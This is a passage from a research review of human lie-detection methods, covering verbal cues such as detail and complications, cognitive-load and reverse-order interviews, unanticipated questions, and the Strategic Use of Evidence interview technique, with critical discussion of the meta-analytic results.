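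DePaulo and colleagues tested 158 cues, so about eight would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were related to lying. They had an average of only eight or nine estimates per cue to distinguish chance results from real ones.

A quarter of the documents in the 2014 analysis were unpublished, and lies were no less detectable in those than in the published ones, so it is unlikely that journals' preferences created the whole effect. This doesn't rule out other kinds of selection, since the writer of an unpublished thesis can also measure a dozen cues and report only those that distinguished liars from truth tellers. Luke's argument matters most for cues with unusually large effects, which some researchers have recommended as practical tools for detecting lies.

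### Details and complications

Recent research has concentrated on what people say rather than how they look, and the amount of detail in a story is one of the better-supported cues. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, cite an earlier pooled d of 0.55 for total details. They also report practitioners' complaints that they can't count every detail during an interview and don't know how many details to expect from an honest person, because some people are more talkative and some events leave more to describe.

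Vrij, Palena and colleagues addressed the first complaint by counting complications, which are larger units than details. A complication is anything that makes the story less simple, such as failing to find a friend at first because he was at a different entrance. Their example sentence contains seven details but only one complication. Truth tellers should report more complications, because real events are untidy and liars prefer to keep their stories simple. To address the second complaint, the researchers added two cues that should be more common in lies. An interviewer can then compare signs of truth with signs of lying in the same statement, without needing a fixed threshold for the number of details.

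| Cue | Example | More common among | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total details | Every time, place, person or action | Truth tellers | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| Complications | A friend waiting at another entrance | Truth tellers | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Common knowledge details | A visit to a famous market, then the beach | Liars | 0.40 to 0.46 |
| Self-handicapping strategies | Forgetting the restaurants because the trip was months ago | Liars | 0.37 to 0.50 |

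The ranges cover people's first account, the new information in a second account, and the two together. Complications held up better than total details when people told the story again, with a d of 0.51 for new complications and 0.28 for new details. A judge relying on one cue alone would be 56% accurate with a d of 0.28 and 62% accurate with a d of 0.62.

These results are respectable for lie detection, but the evidence is narrow. All 14 articles came from Vrij's laboratory, and most used interviews about a trip or memorable event. The results agreed more closely than is usual in deception research, and Vrij, Palena and colleagues acknowledge that their way of coding statements could be producing the effects. The articles included no field studies. No one had yet shown that an interviewer can count complications in real time, although that was the reason for preferring complications to details.

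### Judging by one cue

Judges might detect lies better by relying on one informative cue and ignoring everything else. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies, most of which used level of detail as the cue. In two of the studies, with a total of 338 participants, people read alibis by students who had either spent 15 minutes on campus or staged the theft of an exam. Some participants rated how truthful each alibi was, on a scale from −100 to 100, and their average ratings were almost the same for truths (27) and lies (25). Others, who didn't know that the purpose was to detect lies, rated only how detailed each alibi was. Their average ratings were 37 for truths and 15 for lies.

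The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi, found the cut-off that best separated lies from truths in one study, and applied it to the other. This method was 65% to 67% accurate using ratings of detail, 69% to 70% using ratings of a related cue, how easily somebody could check the account, and 50% to 52% using ratings of truthfulness. Averaging cancels out individual raters' quirks, so these figures apply to a panel, and a single rater would probably do worse.

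In other studies, detail ratings also separated truths from lies in German interview transcripts, and telling people that they were looking for lies did not worsen the results. Video viewers' ratings of how often the speaker looked away barely differed between liars and truth tellers, so the benefit depends on choosing a good cue and doesn't come from simplicity alone.

In the most practical test, four interviewers questioned 44 people and rated their accounts from 0 to 10 for detail. They judged an account truthful if it scored six or more. This rule correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall. With only 44 people, the true overall accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 89%. The study also had no comparison group of interviewers using their own judgment, so it can't show how much the rule contributed.

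The last two studies compared the accuracy of people's verdicts. In the first, people who judged by detail alone were right 59% of the time, compared with 54% for people who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In the second, the figures were 66% and 59%. These gains of five and seven points are smaller than the contrast between panels' ratings, but they are better evidence that a rule can improve an individual's verdict.

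This success is compatible with the lens model, in which judges already lean towards the right cues, if judges know roughly what matters but apply it inconsistently. A rule that makes them use one good cue would then remove some of the inconsistency. The choice of statements probably also helped. Trained coders counted an average of 8.3 checkable details in the true alibis and 3.5 in the false ones, a d of 0.69. For all details in the German transcripts, d was 0.96. Both are well above the 0.28 to 0.45 that Vrij, Palena and colleagues found for total details. A judge relying on the count alone would be right 63% of the time with a d of 0.69 but only 59% with 0.45, so the same instruction would probably achieve less with more typical statements.

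Training programmes have mostly added cues instead. Verschuere and colleagues mention a scheme with 52 cues that takes three weeks to learn, and a $900 million American programme that taught airport security staff to look for 92. They describe the success of such training as limited. People can know a good cue, and even notice it, without basing their verdict on it. In an experiment that Verschuere and colleagues cite, people rated statements on 11 cues and correctly noticed that the truths contained more detail, yet their final verdicts were no better than chance. Bogaard and colleagues found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were no better at recognising lies.

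Verschuere and colleagues tested the single-cue rule only on accounts of recent events that truth tellers were able and willing to describe. Under the rule, an honest person who remembers little would be judged a liar. The researchers also told the liars to lie, to be sure which statements were false. A liar with more at stake, or one who knows the rule, could add details.

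## Experiments that make lying harder work

When ordinary behaviour gives only weak cues, an interviewer can try to strengthen them. One method is to increase the speaker's cognitive load, which is the demand on their attention and working memory, during the interview and see who struggles. It relies on the idea that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. If so, a liar has less attention to spare, and an extra demand should disrupt a lie more than an honest account.

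### Whether lying takes more effort

Vrij and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that lying takes extra mental work, such as suppressing the truth and inventing a story. People who lie in experiments report that it is harder than telling the truth, even when a short answer is enough. In police interviews, real suspects paused more, blinked less and moved their hands less when they lied, and officers who watched the recordings thought the suspects were thinking harder during the lies.

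Computer tasks measure the effort of lying more exactly. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies in which 792 people gave true and false answers by pressing a key. In one common version, participants see a question such as "Is your name Twan?" and lie or tell the truth depending on the colour of the text. On average, truthful answers took 1,019 milliseconds and lies took 1,205. An earlier pooled analysis of 114 studies also found that lies were slower.

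The difference in response time between lies and truths has a d of 1.45, several times larger than the d for the number of details in a story. But the researchers averaged at least 20 lies and 20 truths from each person to get this result. An interviewer hears most answers only once and could hardly notice a delay of a fifth of a second.

Some of the effort of lying continues after the lie is told. *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty* describes an experiment with 64 people, in which participants reacted more slowly to a tone when they had just given a dishonest answer. The suggested reason is that people keep checking a lie after telling it.

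Even so, some lies are easy to tell. A liar who has rehearsed an answer no longer has to invent it, which may be why judges find prepared lies slightly harder to catch. Someone who needs an alibi for Saturday can describe what really happened on Sunday. Only the date is false, and the details fit together because they come from a real memory.

*Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports a playing-card task in which lies were no slower than truths. Participants knew well in advance which card they would lie about, so they may have found lying easy, with little need to suppress the truth as they answered. The paper also cites a study in which truthful answers were slower than lies.

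Honest people also want to be believed. In the experiment *Intrinsic motivation in a virtual reality mock crime*, participants did not plan to put more effort into an interview when they were going to lie than when they were going to tell the truth.

People also differ in how hard they find lying. The review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* describes an experiment in which people who were good at suppressing automatic responses slowed down less when they lied, though other tests of suppression have given conflicting results. If the pattern is real, extra mental load would mainly expose bad liars, who, on Levine's account, are the people judges already catch.

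### Adding a second demand to simple lies

Verschuere and colleagues pooled 21 studies to test how extra load affects the gap between lies and truths. Twelve of the studies gave participants a second task, such as remembering a string of letters. The others used a foreign language, a time limit, lack of sleep, stress or a tiring exercise beforehand.

Mental load slowed truths more than lies, the opposite of what should happen if load overwhelms liars. Truths slowed from 1,019 to 1,054 milliseconds, while lies took 1,201 milliseconds under load, practically the same as without it. The gap between lies and truths shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147. It narrowed reliably in eight studies, widened reliably in two and did not change reliably in eleven.

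On average, load changed the gap between lies and truths by −0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.02). This is a small narrowing, and it depended on the kind of load. The change was −0.56 in the three experiments with a foreign language, but only −0.13 in the twelve with a second task, which could be due to chance. These results aren't enough to conclude that load generally makes lies and truths more alike. But no kind of load reliably widened the gap, although the theory predicts that it should. Journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't explain this failure, because the gap narrowed more in the unpublished studies.

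Verschuere and colleagues suggest that cognitive load interferes with retrieving the truth, so honest people lose the ease that normally distinguishes them from liars. They also suggest that a second task may help liars by giving them something else to concentrate on. People trying to beat a polygraph do mental arithmetic for much the same reason.

In *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020) raised the mental load in steps, hoping to find a level that was too much for liars but comfortable for honest people. Participants read general-knowledge statements aloud and indicated whether each was true. A letter on the screen signalled whether to lie or answer honestly. Participants also had to remember the last word of every statement, in sets that grew from two words to five.

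In the group without effective brain stimulation, people gave the correct honest answer every time when the sets were short, but only 93% to 95% of the time when they were long. They followed the instruction to lie 81% of the time in the shortest sets and 91% in the longest. The gap between truths and lies fell from 19 percentage points to four. The gap in response times did not widen either. This result comes from 16 people, and the change in the accuracy gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy on honest answers started at 100%, so it could only fall.

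The other participants received a weak electric current through the scalp, over a part of the brain that helps people hold back responses and keep words in mind. One of the four kinds of stimulation lowered the accuracy of honest answers to about 90% and left lies unchanged. Sánchez and colleagues compared three of the five groups after seeing the pattern in the data, and even then the difference fell just short of significance, so the result justifies little more than another experiment.

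Lying by pressing a key also involves little of what makes a real lie demanding. Participants don't have to invent a story or remember it for later, so these tasks mostly test whether suppressing the truth takes effort. In a more recent experiment, reported in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found that response times were related to how accurately judges detected lies, but that cognitive load was unrelated to anything they measured.

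### Telling the story backwards

Researchers have tried to exploit the mental effort of lying in three ways. Some make the interview more mentally demanding. Others encourage the speaker to say more, on the theory that honest people have more to tell. Others ask unexpected questions, which an honest person can answer from memory but a liar is unlikely to have prepared for.

The best-known way to impose mental load is to ask for the story in reverse order, as Vrij and colleagues did in the Connect 4 study. They chose it because people store events in the order they happen, and because telling a story backwards disrupts the familiar script that helps someone reconstruct it. Reverse order might be harder for liars because lying and reversing draw on the same limited pool of attention, or because liars have to switch rapidly between the two. Vrij and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations,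 since both predict that liars will do worse.

The table shows average results for the eighty students. The first six measures are the predicted signs of mental effort that differed between liars and truth tellers in the backwards interviews.

| Measure | Backwards, truth | Backwards, lie | Normal order, truth | Normal order, lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things heard | 9.0 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| Details of place and time | 19.0 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
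| Mentions of thoughts or reasoning | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Words per minute | 164 | 142 | 163 | 169 |
| Hesitations per 100 words | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Speech errors per 100 words | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Blinks per minute | 17.4 | 27.1 | 19.6 | 24.8 |
| Leg and foot movements per minute | 5.2 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 6.3 |

The count of six cues against one makes the evidence for reverse order look stronger than it is, because a cue can be significant in one kind of interview and just miss significance in the other even when the two results differ little. Showing that reverse order widens the gap between liars and truth tellers requires a direct comparison of the two gaps. Among the six signs of effort, that comparison was significant for things heard and speaking speed, close to significant for details of place and time and for hesitations, and not significant for speech errors or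 mentions of reasoning. Two clear results out of the 14 predicted are still more than chance would usually produce.

Vrij and colleagues predicted that liars would blink less and move their legs less, because people who think hard tend to keep still. In the backwards interviews liars did more of both, which the researchers attributed to nervousness. They may be right, since students who told the story backwards expected to do worse. But if researchers can attribute fewer blinks to effort and more blinks to nerves, hardly any result can count against the theory.

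Neequaye reviewed 24 publications in *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022) and found that researchers drew on the same set of reasons for expecting cognitive load to expose lies, but not systematically, so critics have no agreed explanation to test. In *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023), he examined seven of those reasons, including the effort of suppressing the truth, and argued that nobody knows how well each one supports the method.

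A replication also cast doubt on the method. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated a pair of experiments that Vrij, Leal, Mann and Fisher had published in 2012. They registered their plan, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Participants completed a mission and then gave two interviews, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. In both they told the story forwards and backwards. True accounts were more detailed and more plausible than false ones, but reverse order did not increase the difference on the original study's cues or on those the researchers added. Nor did it improve the overall accuracy of people who judged the interviews from transcripts or videos.

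Vrij and Leal (2023) largely accepted the conclusion in a reply written when the replication first appeared online. They agreed that reverse order isn't useful as a way of imposing load, and said that Vrij had already advised against it in 2016 because accuracy was too low. They also advised against two other demands they had tried, making senders keep eye contact and making them remember a car's number plate. The differences were weak, and they doubted that a real interviewer could impose such instructions.

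Vrij and Leal disputed some details of the replication. Its senders were less motivated, and an honest person who makes little effort when telling a long story backwards will sound like a liar. The judges were online workers, and the procedure didn't check whether they were paying attention. Either problem could have hidden a small effect. Vrij and Leal also acknowledged that the 2012 effects were weak enough that a failed replication was always a fair possibility.

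### When the truth is the harder story

Asking for an account in reverse order may do harm when the truth is difficult to describe. Airport and border staff often want to know what travellers are going to do. Honest travellers have no memory of a future event to report, so they have to imagine it, which also takes effort.

Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015), in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, asked nine students to plan how they would fetch a book and a periodical from a library. Ten others planned to steal the items and could prepare a cover story. A confederate stopped each student on the way, and an interviewer asked them to describe what they had been about to do, either in chronological order or in reverse. Then 145 people watched all 19 interviews.

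Observers correctly judged 47% of the truth tellers who gave their accounts in the normal order but only 37% of those who gave them in reverse. For liars the figures were 36% and 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Observers thought the truth tellers were working harder than the liars in both kinds of interview, and reverse order increased the truth tellers' apparent effort more than the liars'. A second group of 84 observers, who did not know the study was about lying, also saw more signs of effort and anxiety in the honest students when they used reverse order, but saw little difference in the liars.

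This fits the theory, which applies only when the truth comes easily, but only four truth tellers told their plans backwards. If two of them were awkward speakers, 145 observers would all have seen the same awkwardness. All the accuracy rates were also below 50%, which suggests that the speakers were unusual. The study is better evidence that mental load can make honest people look dishonest than of how often it does.

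### Encouraging honest people to say more

Vrij and Leal now rely much less on cognitive load and start from the different strategies that liars and truth tellers bring to an interview. *Verbal Lie Detection* (2022), a review, explains that liars try to keep their stories simple, partly because every extra detail gives an investigator something to check. Truth tellers are generally willing to say everything but leave out much of what they know, because they aren't sure how much the interviewer wants, don't feel like going on, or have trouble remembering. An interviewer who removes those obstacles should get more information from truth tellers than from liars.

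This approach uses reverse order for a new purpose, to help honest people remember more. Telling the story backwards, after they have already told it a few times, gives them another way to search their memory and often brings out something new. Vrij and Leal cite three studies in which truth tellers added more information than liars after this instruction.

In the Connect 4 experiment, liars mentioned 3.5 fewer things they had heard when they told the story backwards, as the load theory predicts. But truth tellers mentioned 2.75 more, which contributed nearly as much to the change in the gap between the groups. With twenty people in each group, that increase could be due to chance. But the idea that telling a story backwards aids memory explains it at least as well as the idea that it mainly burdens liars.

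In *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) also consider encouraging people to say more the most promising of the three techniques. However, in the data that Vrij, Palena and colleagues pooled, the new details and complications in a second account separated liars from truth tellers no better than those in the first. Encouraging people to say more can still help, since a judge who hears two accounts has more evidence, but it doesn't necessarily produce stronger cues.

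The scoring of these accounts also has problems. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) uses complications as an example and warns that the many choices involved in coding a statement can lead to false positives. If coders or analysts can reasonably define a complication in several ways, one of those definitions may separate liars from truth tellers by chance.

### Unanticipated questions

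Liars prepare for the questions they expect, so unexpected questions should make them improvise. Studies of what speakers say give this some support. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes an experiment on travel plans in which honest and lying participants gave similar answers to expected questions, but liars gave fewer details in their answers to unexpected ones. An experiment with a mock crime found a similar pattern.

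In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) tested whether interviewers can use the difference. Of 120 students, half walked between two buildings to collect coloured boxes. The other half received the same instructions and campus map but stayed behind, and had five minutes to prepare a story about having done the task. Ten doctoral students, who did not know who was lying, each carried out twelve interviews using fixed lists of questions.

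Every list began with five general questions, followed by five more that were either general, about how the sender had planned the task, or about space and time. The space and time questions included requests to describe the second room in detail and to tell the whole story backwards. The interviewers gave their verdicts immediately afterwards. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five answers, one honest and one dishonest for each type of question.

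| Last five questions | Interviewers: truths | Interviewers: lies | Interviewers: overall | Readers: truths | Readers: lies | Readers: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 68% |

Unanticipated questions about space and time raised accuracy by 17 points among interviewers and 16 among readers. Parkhouse and Ormerod concluded from their significance tests that the unanticipated questions, especially these, helped the readers but not the interviewers. But the interviewers made only 40 judgments about each type of question and the readers made 222, so a gain of the same size could be significant for the readers and not for the interviewers. With 40 judgments, an observed accuracy of 65% is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 50%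 to 80%.

The interviewers' result is therefore inconclusive rather than a failure. However, the type of question made no significant difference to their overall accuracy when they rated honesty on a seven-point scale, which is evidence against a large benefit. The readers' result is also limited because it comes from only ten honest and ten dishonest transcripts for each type of question.

If reading does work better, it may be because readers aren't distracted by the sender's manner or by having to ask the next question. Interviewers who gave more reasons based on what the sender had said were more accurate, a statistically reliable relationship that explained about 5% of the variation. Those who relied on manner tended to be less accurate, but that relationship wasn't statistically reliable.

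The study gives clearer evidence against the usual explanation of why unanticipated questions work, which is that they burden liars more than truth tellers. On a seven-point scale of how demanding they found the interview, liars averaged 4.5 and truth tellers 2.3. Unanticipated questions raised the ratings by about a point compared with general ones, equally for both groups.

Asking surprising questions wasn't enough either. Senders found the planning questions just as unexpected as those about space and time, but interviewers who used the planning questions did no better than guessing, and the questions helped readers only a little. One planning question was what the sender would have done if the main door had been locked. The door hadn't been a problem for anyone, so honest senders had no event to remember, and the liars had read the same advice about planning another way in. But only the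 truth tellers had seen the second room, so only they could answer questions about it from memory. A surprising question should help when the honest person has a memory to draw on and the liar doesn't.

### The dispute over the pooled results

In 2017 Vrij, Fisher and Blank pooled research on all three techniques. Fourteen of the studies compared a new interview directly with a standard one. Accuracy was 71% with the new interviews and 56% with the standard ones, a 15-point gain that is far larger than any gain in Bond and DePaulo's data.

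Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, reanalysed the same studies and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that Vrij and his co-authors had combined studies in which people judged whether senders were lying with studies in which a statistical formula classified the senders from coded cues. They also objected that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the strongest support for the cognitive approach came from the least reliable data.

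Vrij, Fisher and Blank replied with separate figures. Human judges had improved from 48% to 62%, and statistical classification from 64% to 79%.

The gain in accuracy was 14 points for people and 15 for formulas, so combining the two did not create it. Combining them did make the level of accuracy misleading, because a reader who saw 71% could easily have supposed that people reach it, when the human judges were right 62% of the time.

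The objection about the standard interviews is harder to answer. Human judges did worse than guessing on those interviews, as the officers in the Connect 4 study had. The 62% accuracy is 14 points above their score but only eight above the usual 54%. The larger figure is reasonable if the liars were unusually good in both kinds of interview.

But chance can also lower the results for the standard interviews, and selection can then exaggerate the gain. If many small studies test a new technique that does nothing, some will show an apparent benefit because judges of the standard interviews happened to do badly. Researchers are keenest to write up those studies, and journals are keenest to publish them. Such selection would produce an average like the 48% found across the standard interviews. The true gain for human judges is probably smaller than 14 points, but the 14 studies can't show how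 much smaller.

Brennen and Magnussen reported the criticism at length. They thought the techniques appeared to detect some signs of lying, but with many errors.

### Observers who know what to look for

Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, avoided the problem of mixed measures by pooling only judgments made by people. They also separated naive observers, who had no guidance, from informed observers, who were told which cues to pay attention to.

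| Observers | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| All, after correction for publication bias | 55% | 49% to 61% |
| Naive | 52% | 49% to 56% |
| Informed | 76% | 72% to 80% |

The overall figure of 60% is roughly the average for a mix of two naive observers to every informed one, so it describes neither group. Correcting for publication bias lowers it to about the accuracy observers reach with ordinary statements, but the interval includes both no ability and most of the ability originally estimated.

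Naive observers detected lies no better than people watching ordinary conversations. If the interviews made liars behave differently, the difference didn't make these observers more accurate. This suggests that a clever question won't make a lie obvious to just any listener. For imposed load alone, Vrij and Leal cite an accuracy of 58% from the same analysis, a figure that includes informed observers.

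Other research suggests that the guidance doesn't fully explain the informed observers' accuracy. When Verschuere, Lin and colleagues told people to judge ordinary statements by detail alone, accuracy was only five to seven points higher than among people who considered several cues. Even formulas that combine many cues classify only about 68% of ordinary statements correctly. If informed observers really reach 76%, the interviews must be producing cues that ordinary statements don't contain. That would mean the techniques do widen the difference between liars and truth tellers, but observers need guidance on where to look for it.

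There is good reason to doubt that the 76% would hold up in practice, because the naive and informed observers mostly come from different studies, which may also have differed in their senders, their interviews and the strength of their cues. A fair test would randomly assign observers to receive guidance or not, and show both groups both kinds of interview, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the guidance.

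The choice of cues can also inflate accuracy. Vrij and Leal describe forced turn-taking, in which an interviewer questions two people together and repeatedly interrupts one to make the other continue the story. Honest pairs continued more smoothly, while lying pairs waited longer and more often repeated what the partner had just said. Observers told to watch for these three signs were right 76.7% of the time. Vrij and Leal believe this is the closest they have come to using cognitive load successfully. But if researchers choose cues because they distinguished liars from truth-tellers in one group of senders, observers given the same advice may be less accurate with new senders, just as formulas are.

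Mac Giolla and Luke themselves warned about signs of publication bias and large differences between studies, and noted that researchers had hardly examined countermeasures. A liar who knows the interviewer is listening for hesitation can practise answering quickly, and one who expects to tell the story backwards can rehearse it that way.

Even if the 76% accuracy rate held up despite these problems, and was the same for truths and lies, about three in four accusations would be false when one statement in ten is a lie.

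## Experiments in which the questioner holds back evidence

A questioner who already knows part of what happened can compare a sender's answers with the facts, rather than having to look for signs of lying in the answers alone. In the early 2000s, Maria Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and other psychologists in Sweden developed an interview method called the Strategic Use of Evidence (SUE), which makes this comparison more informative by controlling when the sender finds out what the questioner knows. It relies on a cue called statement-evidence inconsistency, a conflict between what a sender says and what the questioner independently knows.

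### The method and the reasoning behind it

Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, her doctoral thesis, describes how interviewers prepare. They go through the case file, pick out every fact that might incriminate the suspect and plan questions about each one. The interview then has three stages:

1. The suspect gives a free account of where they were and what they did. The interviewer mentions no evidence.
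2. The interviewer asks specific questions about matters the evidence covers, without revealing that there is any. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove.
3. The interviewer discloses the evidence.

The second stage can also rule out innocent explanations. A suspect who hears about the car at the start can say that a friend had borrowed it. If the suspect has already said that nobody else drove it that day, giving that explanation would mean changing the story.

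The method depends on guilty suspects wanting to hide parts of what happened, while innocent suspects benefit if the interviewer learns all of it. In a free account, a guilty suspect can leave those parts out. A direct question forces the suspect to either admit something that may be damaging or deny it, and Hartwig found that guilty suspects tended to deny it. She compared this to the way people and animals first avoid a threat, then try to escape when they can't avoid it. She acknowledged that she arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

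In her research, about 38% of innocent suspects had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 61% of guilty suspects. Most of the innocent suspects simply meant to tell the interviewer what had happened, and many expected the interviewer to see that they were innocent.

### One theft, two interviews

In Hartwig's mock theft, guilty students took money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent students visited the same shop on an errand that required them to touch the briefcase. The interviewer knew that witnesses had seen the suspect in the shop and that the suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase. Both facts were true of every suspect, so the evidence alone could not show who had taken the money.

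The answers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Hartwig reports.

| Stage | Guilty, evidence first | Guilty, evidence last | Innocent, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | Went into the shop for wrapping paper and moved a briefcase to reach it | Walked around town and went home | Went into the shop for wrapping paper and moved a briefcase to reach it |
| In the shop that day? | Yes | No | Yes |
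| Touched a briefcase? | Yes, to move it | No, never saw one | Yes, to move it |
| Conflict with the evidence | None | Witnesses and fingerprints | None |

When the interviewer starts with the evidence, the thief learns which two facts the story has to explain and makes up an errand that explains both, which is the same story the innocent customer tells. When the interviewer keeps the evidence until last, the thief doesn't mention the shop in the free account and then denies having been there. The interviewer can see immediately that this contradicts the evidence, but the thief finds out only when the interviewer discloses it. If the thief then claims to remember the briefcase, the thief has given two incompatible accounts.

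Police nevertheless often start by presenting the evidence against the suspect. Hartwig cites a 1996 analysis of 182 American interrogations in which they typically did so, and some interrogation manuals recommend it.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, compared early and late disclosure of the evidence using interviews with 58 suspects. The 116 student observers had no guidance about what to look for. Those who watched late disclosure were right 62% of the time, and those who watched early disclosure 43%. As the researchers expected, liars mentioned the evidence less and contradicted it more than truth tellers did when it was disclosed late. When it was disclosed early, both groups mentioned it equally often and seldom contradicted it. Observers were also more likely to disbelieve suspects who contradicted the evidence or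 didn't mention it.

As in the load experiments, the comparison group did worse than guessing. Against the usual 54%, the gain is only about eight points, and it came mainly from catching liars. Observers who saw the evidence disclosed late correctly judged about 68% of the lies but only 54% of the truths. Hartwig suggests that they took a contradiction as a sign of lying but did not take its absence as a sign of honesty, so when there was none they judged by the suspect's manner.

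### Police trainees who asked the questions

Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested whether interviewers could learn to use the method. Eighty-two Swedish police trainees each read the case file and then interviewed one student suspect in a similar mock theft. Half of the trainees first had about three hours of training, in which they watched examples, learned to find the incriminating facts in a case file and practised on each other. The others questioned the suspect however they liked.

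The trained interviewers were right 85% of the time and the untrained ones 56%. Hartwig's thesis also reports how many suspects in each group thought the interviewer would believe them.

| Suspects | Expected the interviewer to believe them | Were believed |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tellers, trained interviewer | 85% | 85% |
| Liars, trained interviewer | 42% | 14% |
| Truth tellers, untrained interviewer | 81% | 57% |
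| Liars, untrained interviewer | 60% | 45% |

Training improved judgments of honest suspects almost as much as judgments of liars, so it did more than make the interviewers suspicious. Having the evidence was not enough, because untrained interviewers had the same evidence and did little better than people who watch strangers on film. They got fewer contradictions from liars than trained interviewers did, and their verdicts were not significantly related to the contradictions they did get.

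Liars also reported more mental effort than truth tellers when a trained interviewer questioned them, but not when an untrained one did. Interviews designed to impose cognitive load have had trouble producing this difference, because they make answering harder for honest people too. A question about the briefcase takes an honest person no extra effort, since they remember the answer and have no reason to hide it.

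The figure of 85% comes from 41 interviews, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%. The trained group learned both how to question the suspect and why contradictions matter, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Hartwig listed other limits: the crime was simple, the suspects were students, and nobody tested whether the skill lasted.

### Later trials and pooled results

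Later trials with serving officers produced lower figures. In one, 59 American law enforcement officers each interviewed a person who had either committed a simulated security breach or done something harmless. Officers trained in SUE withheld the evidence as instructed and based their verdicts on contradictions. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for untrained officers. If the groups were about equal in size, the trained officers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 79%. The 22-point gain is not far below the 29 points in Sweden, but the comparison group again did worse than guessing.

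Another trial found no benefit from waiting until the end of the interview to reveal the evidence. Five police officers learned three kinds of interview and used each with ten people who had played a computer game as either a terrorist or a builder.

| Interview | Lies judged correctly | Truths judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | 53% | 47% |
| Evidence last | 54% | 42% |
| Evidence revealed in stages | 67% | 74% |

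The same officers used all three methods, so differences in talent can't explain the result. But there were only five officers, and the researchers had designed the third method themselves. The game also gave suspects more to talk about than a theft from a briefcase does, and an interviewer who holds back all the evidence until the end of a long interview has more to keep track of.

Weighted by the number of interviews, average accuracy in these trials is about 65% when interviewers hold the evidence until after the questions, and 50% in the comparison interviews. These figures are rough because some comparison interviewers were untrained, while others were trained but disclosed the evidence early. The 65% is still probably a better guide than the 85% to what an organisation could expect. In their 2025 review *Scientific Interrogation*, Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues (including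 Hartwig and Granhag) still use the Swedish trainees' figures to illustrate what the training achieves.

Most of the other experiments counted how often speakers contradicted the evidence, rather than how often observers judged them correctly. Hartwig, Granhag and Timothy Luke pooled the research on early and late disclosure in 2014, and Oleszkiewicz and Watson updated their analysis in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021). *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* reports an effect of d = 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.43) for the first analysis and d = 1.72 (1.18 to 2.25), on a nearly identical scale, for the second. Both are far above the 0.10 of a typical behavioural cue.

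Oleszkiewicz and Watson found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more than innocent ones, and that guilty suspects did so more often when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late or gradually than when it came first. They advised considerable caution about the size of some of these effects, because small studies appeared to have found larger effects than big ones, which publication bias can cause. Their comparison of gradual disclosure with the other methods covered only guilty suspects, so it can't show whether gradual disclosure also makes innocent people contradict the evidence more.

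Brimbal and Luke estimated that, in SUE interviews alone, guilty and innocent suspects differed in their contradictions by a d of 1.83. If contradictions followed a bell curve in each group, someone who judged by them alone would be right about 82% of the time. The Swedish trainees were about that accurate, but the American officers were less so, which suggests that interviewers don't always bring out a difference this large or use it consistently.

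Researchers have not settled when a questioner should disclose evidence. The questioner can reveal it in stages, starting with something vague, such as a report that the suspect was in the area, and ending with the fingerprints. This gives the suspect several chances to explain or contradict the facts, but it also tells the suspect that evidence exists. In an experiment with 86 students, liars who heard the evidence piece by piece gave accounts more consistent with it as the interview went on.

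Some recent work studies how interviewers can use evidence to get more information from suspects. An interviewer who repeatedly turns out to know more than expected may persuade a guilty suspect that withholding information is risky. In an experiment with 300 guilty mock suspects, interviewers who calmly challenged every contradiction as it arose obtained more new information than interviewers who asked direct questions and showed no evidence. That is useful to an investigator, but because every suspect was guilty, the experiment didn't test whether anyone can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

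### Suspects who know or guess the tactic

A guilty suspect who understands the method can counter it by admitting everything the interviewer might be able to prove and denying only the crime. The thief would mention both the shop visit and the briefcase without being asked, so the evidence would not contradict the thief's account.

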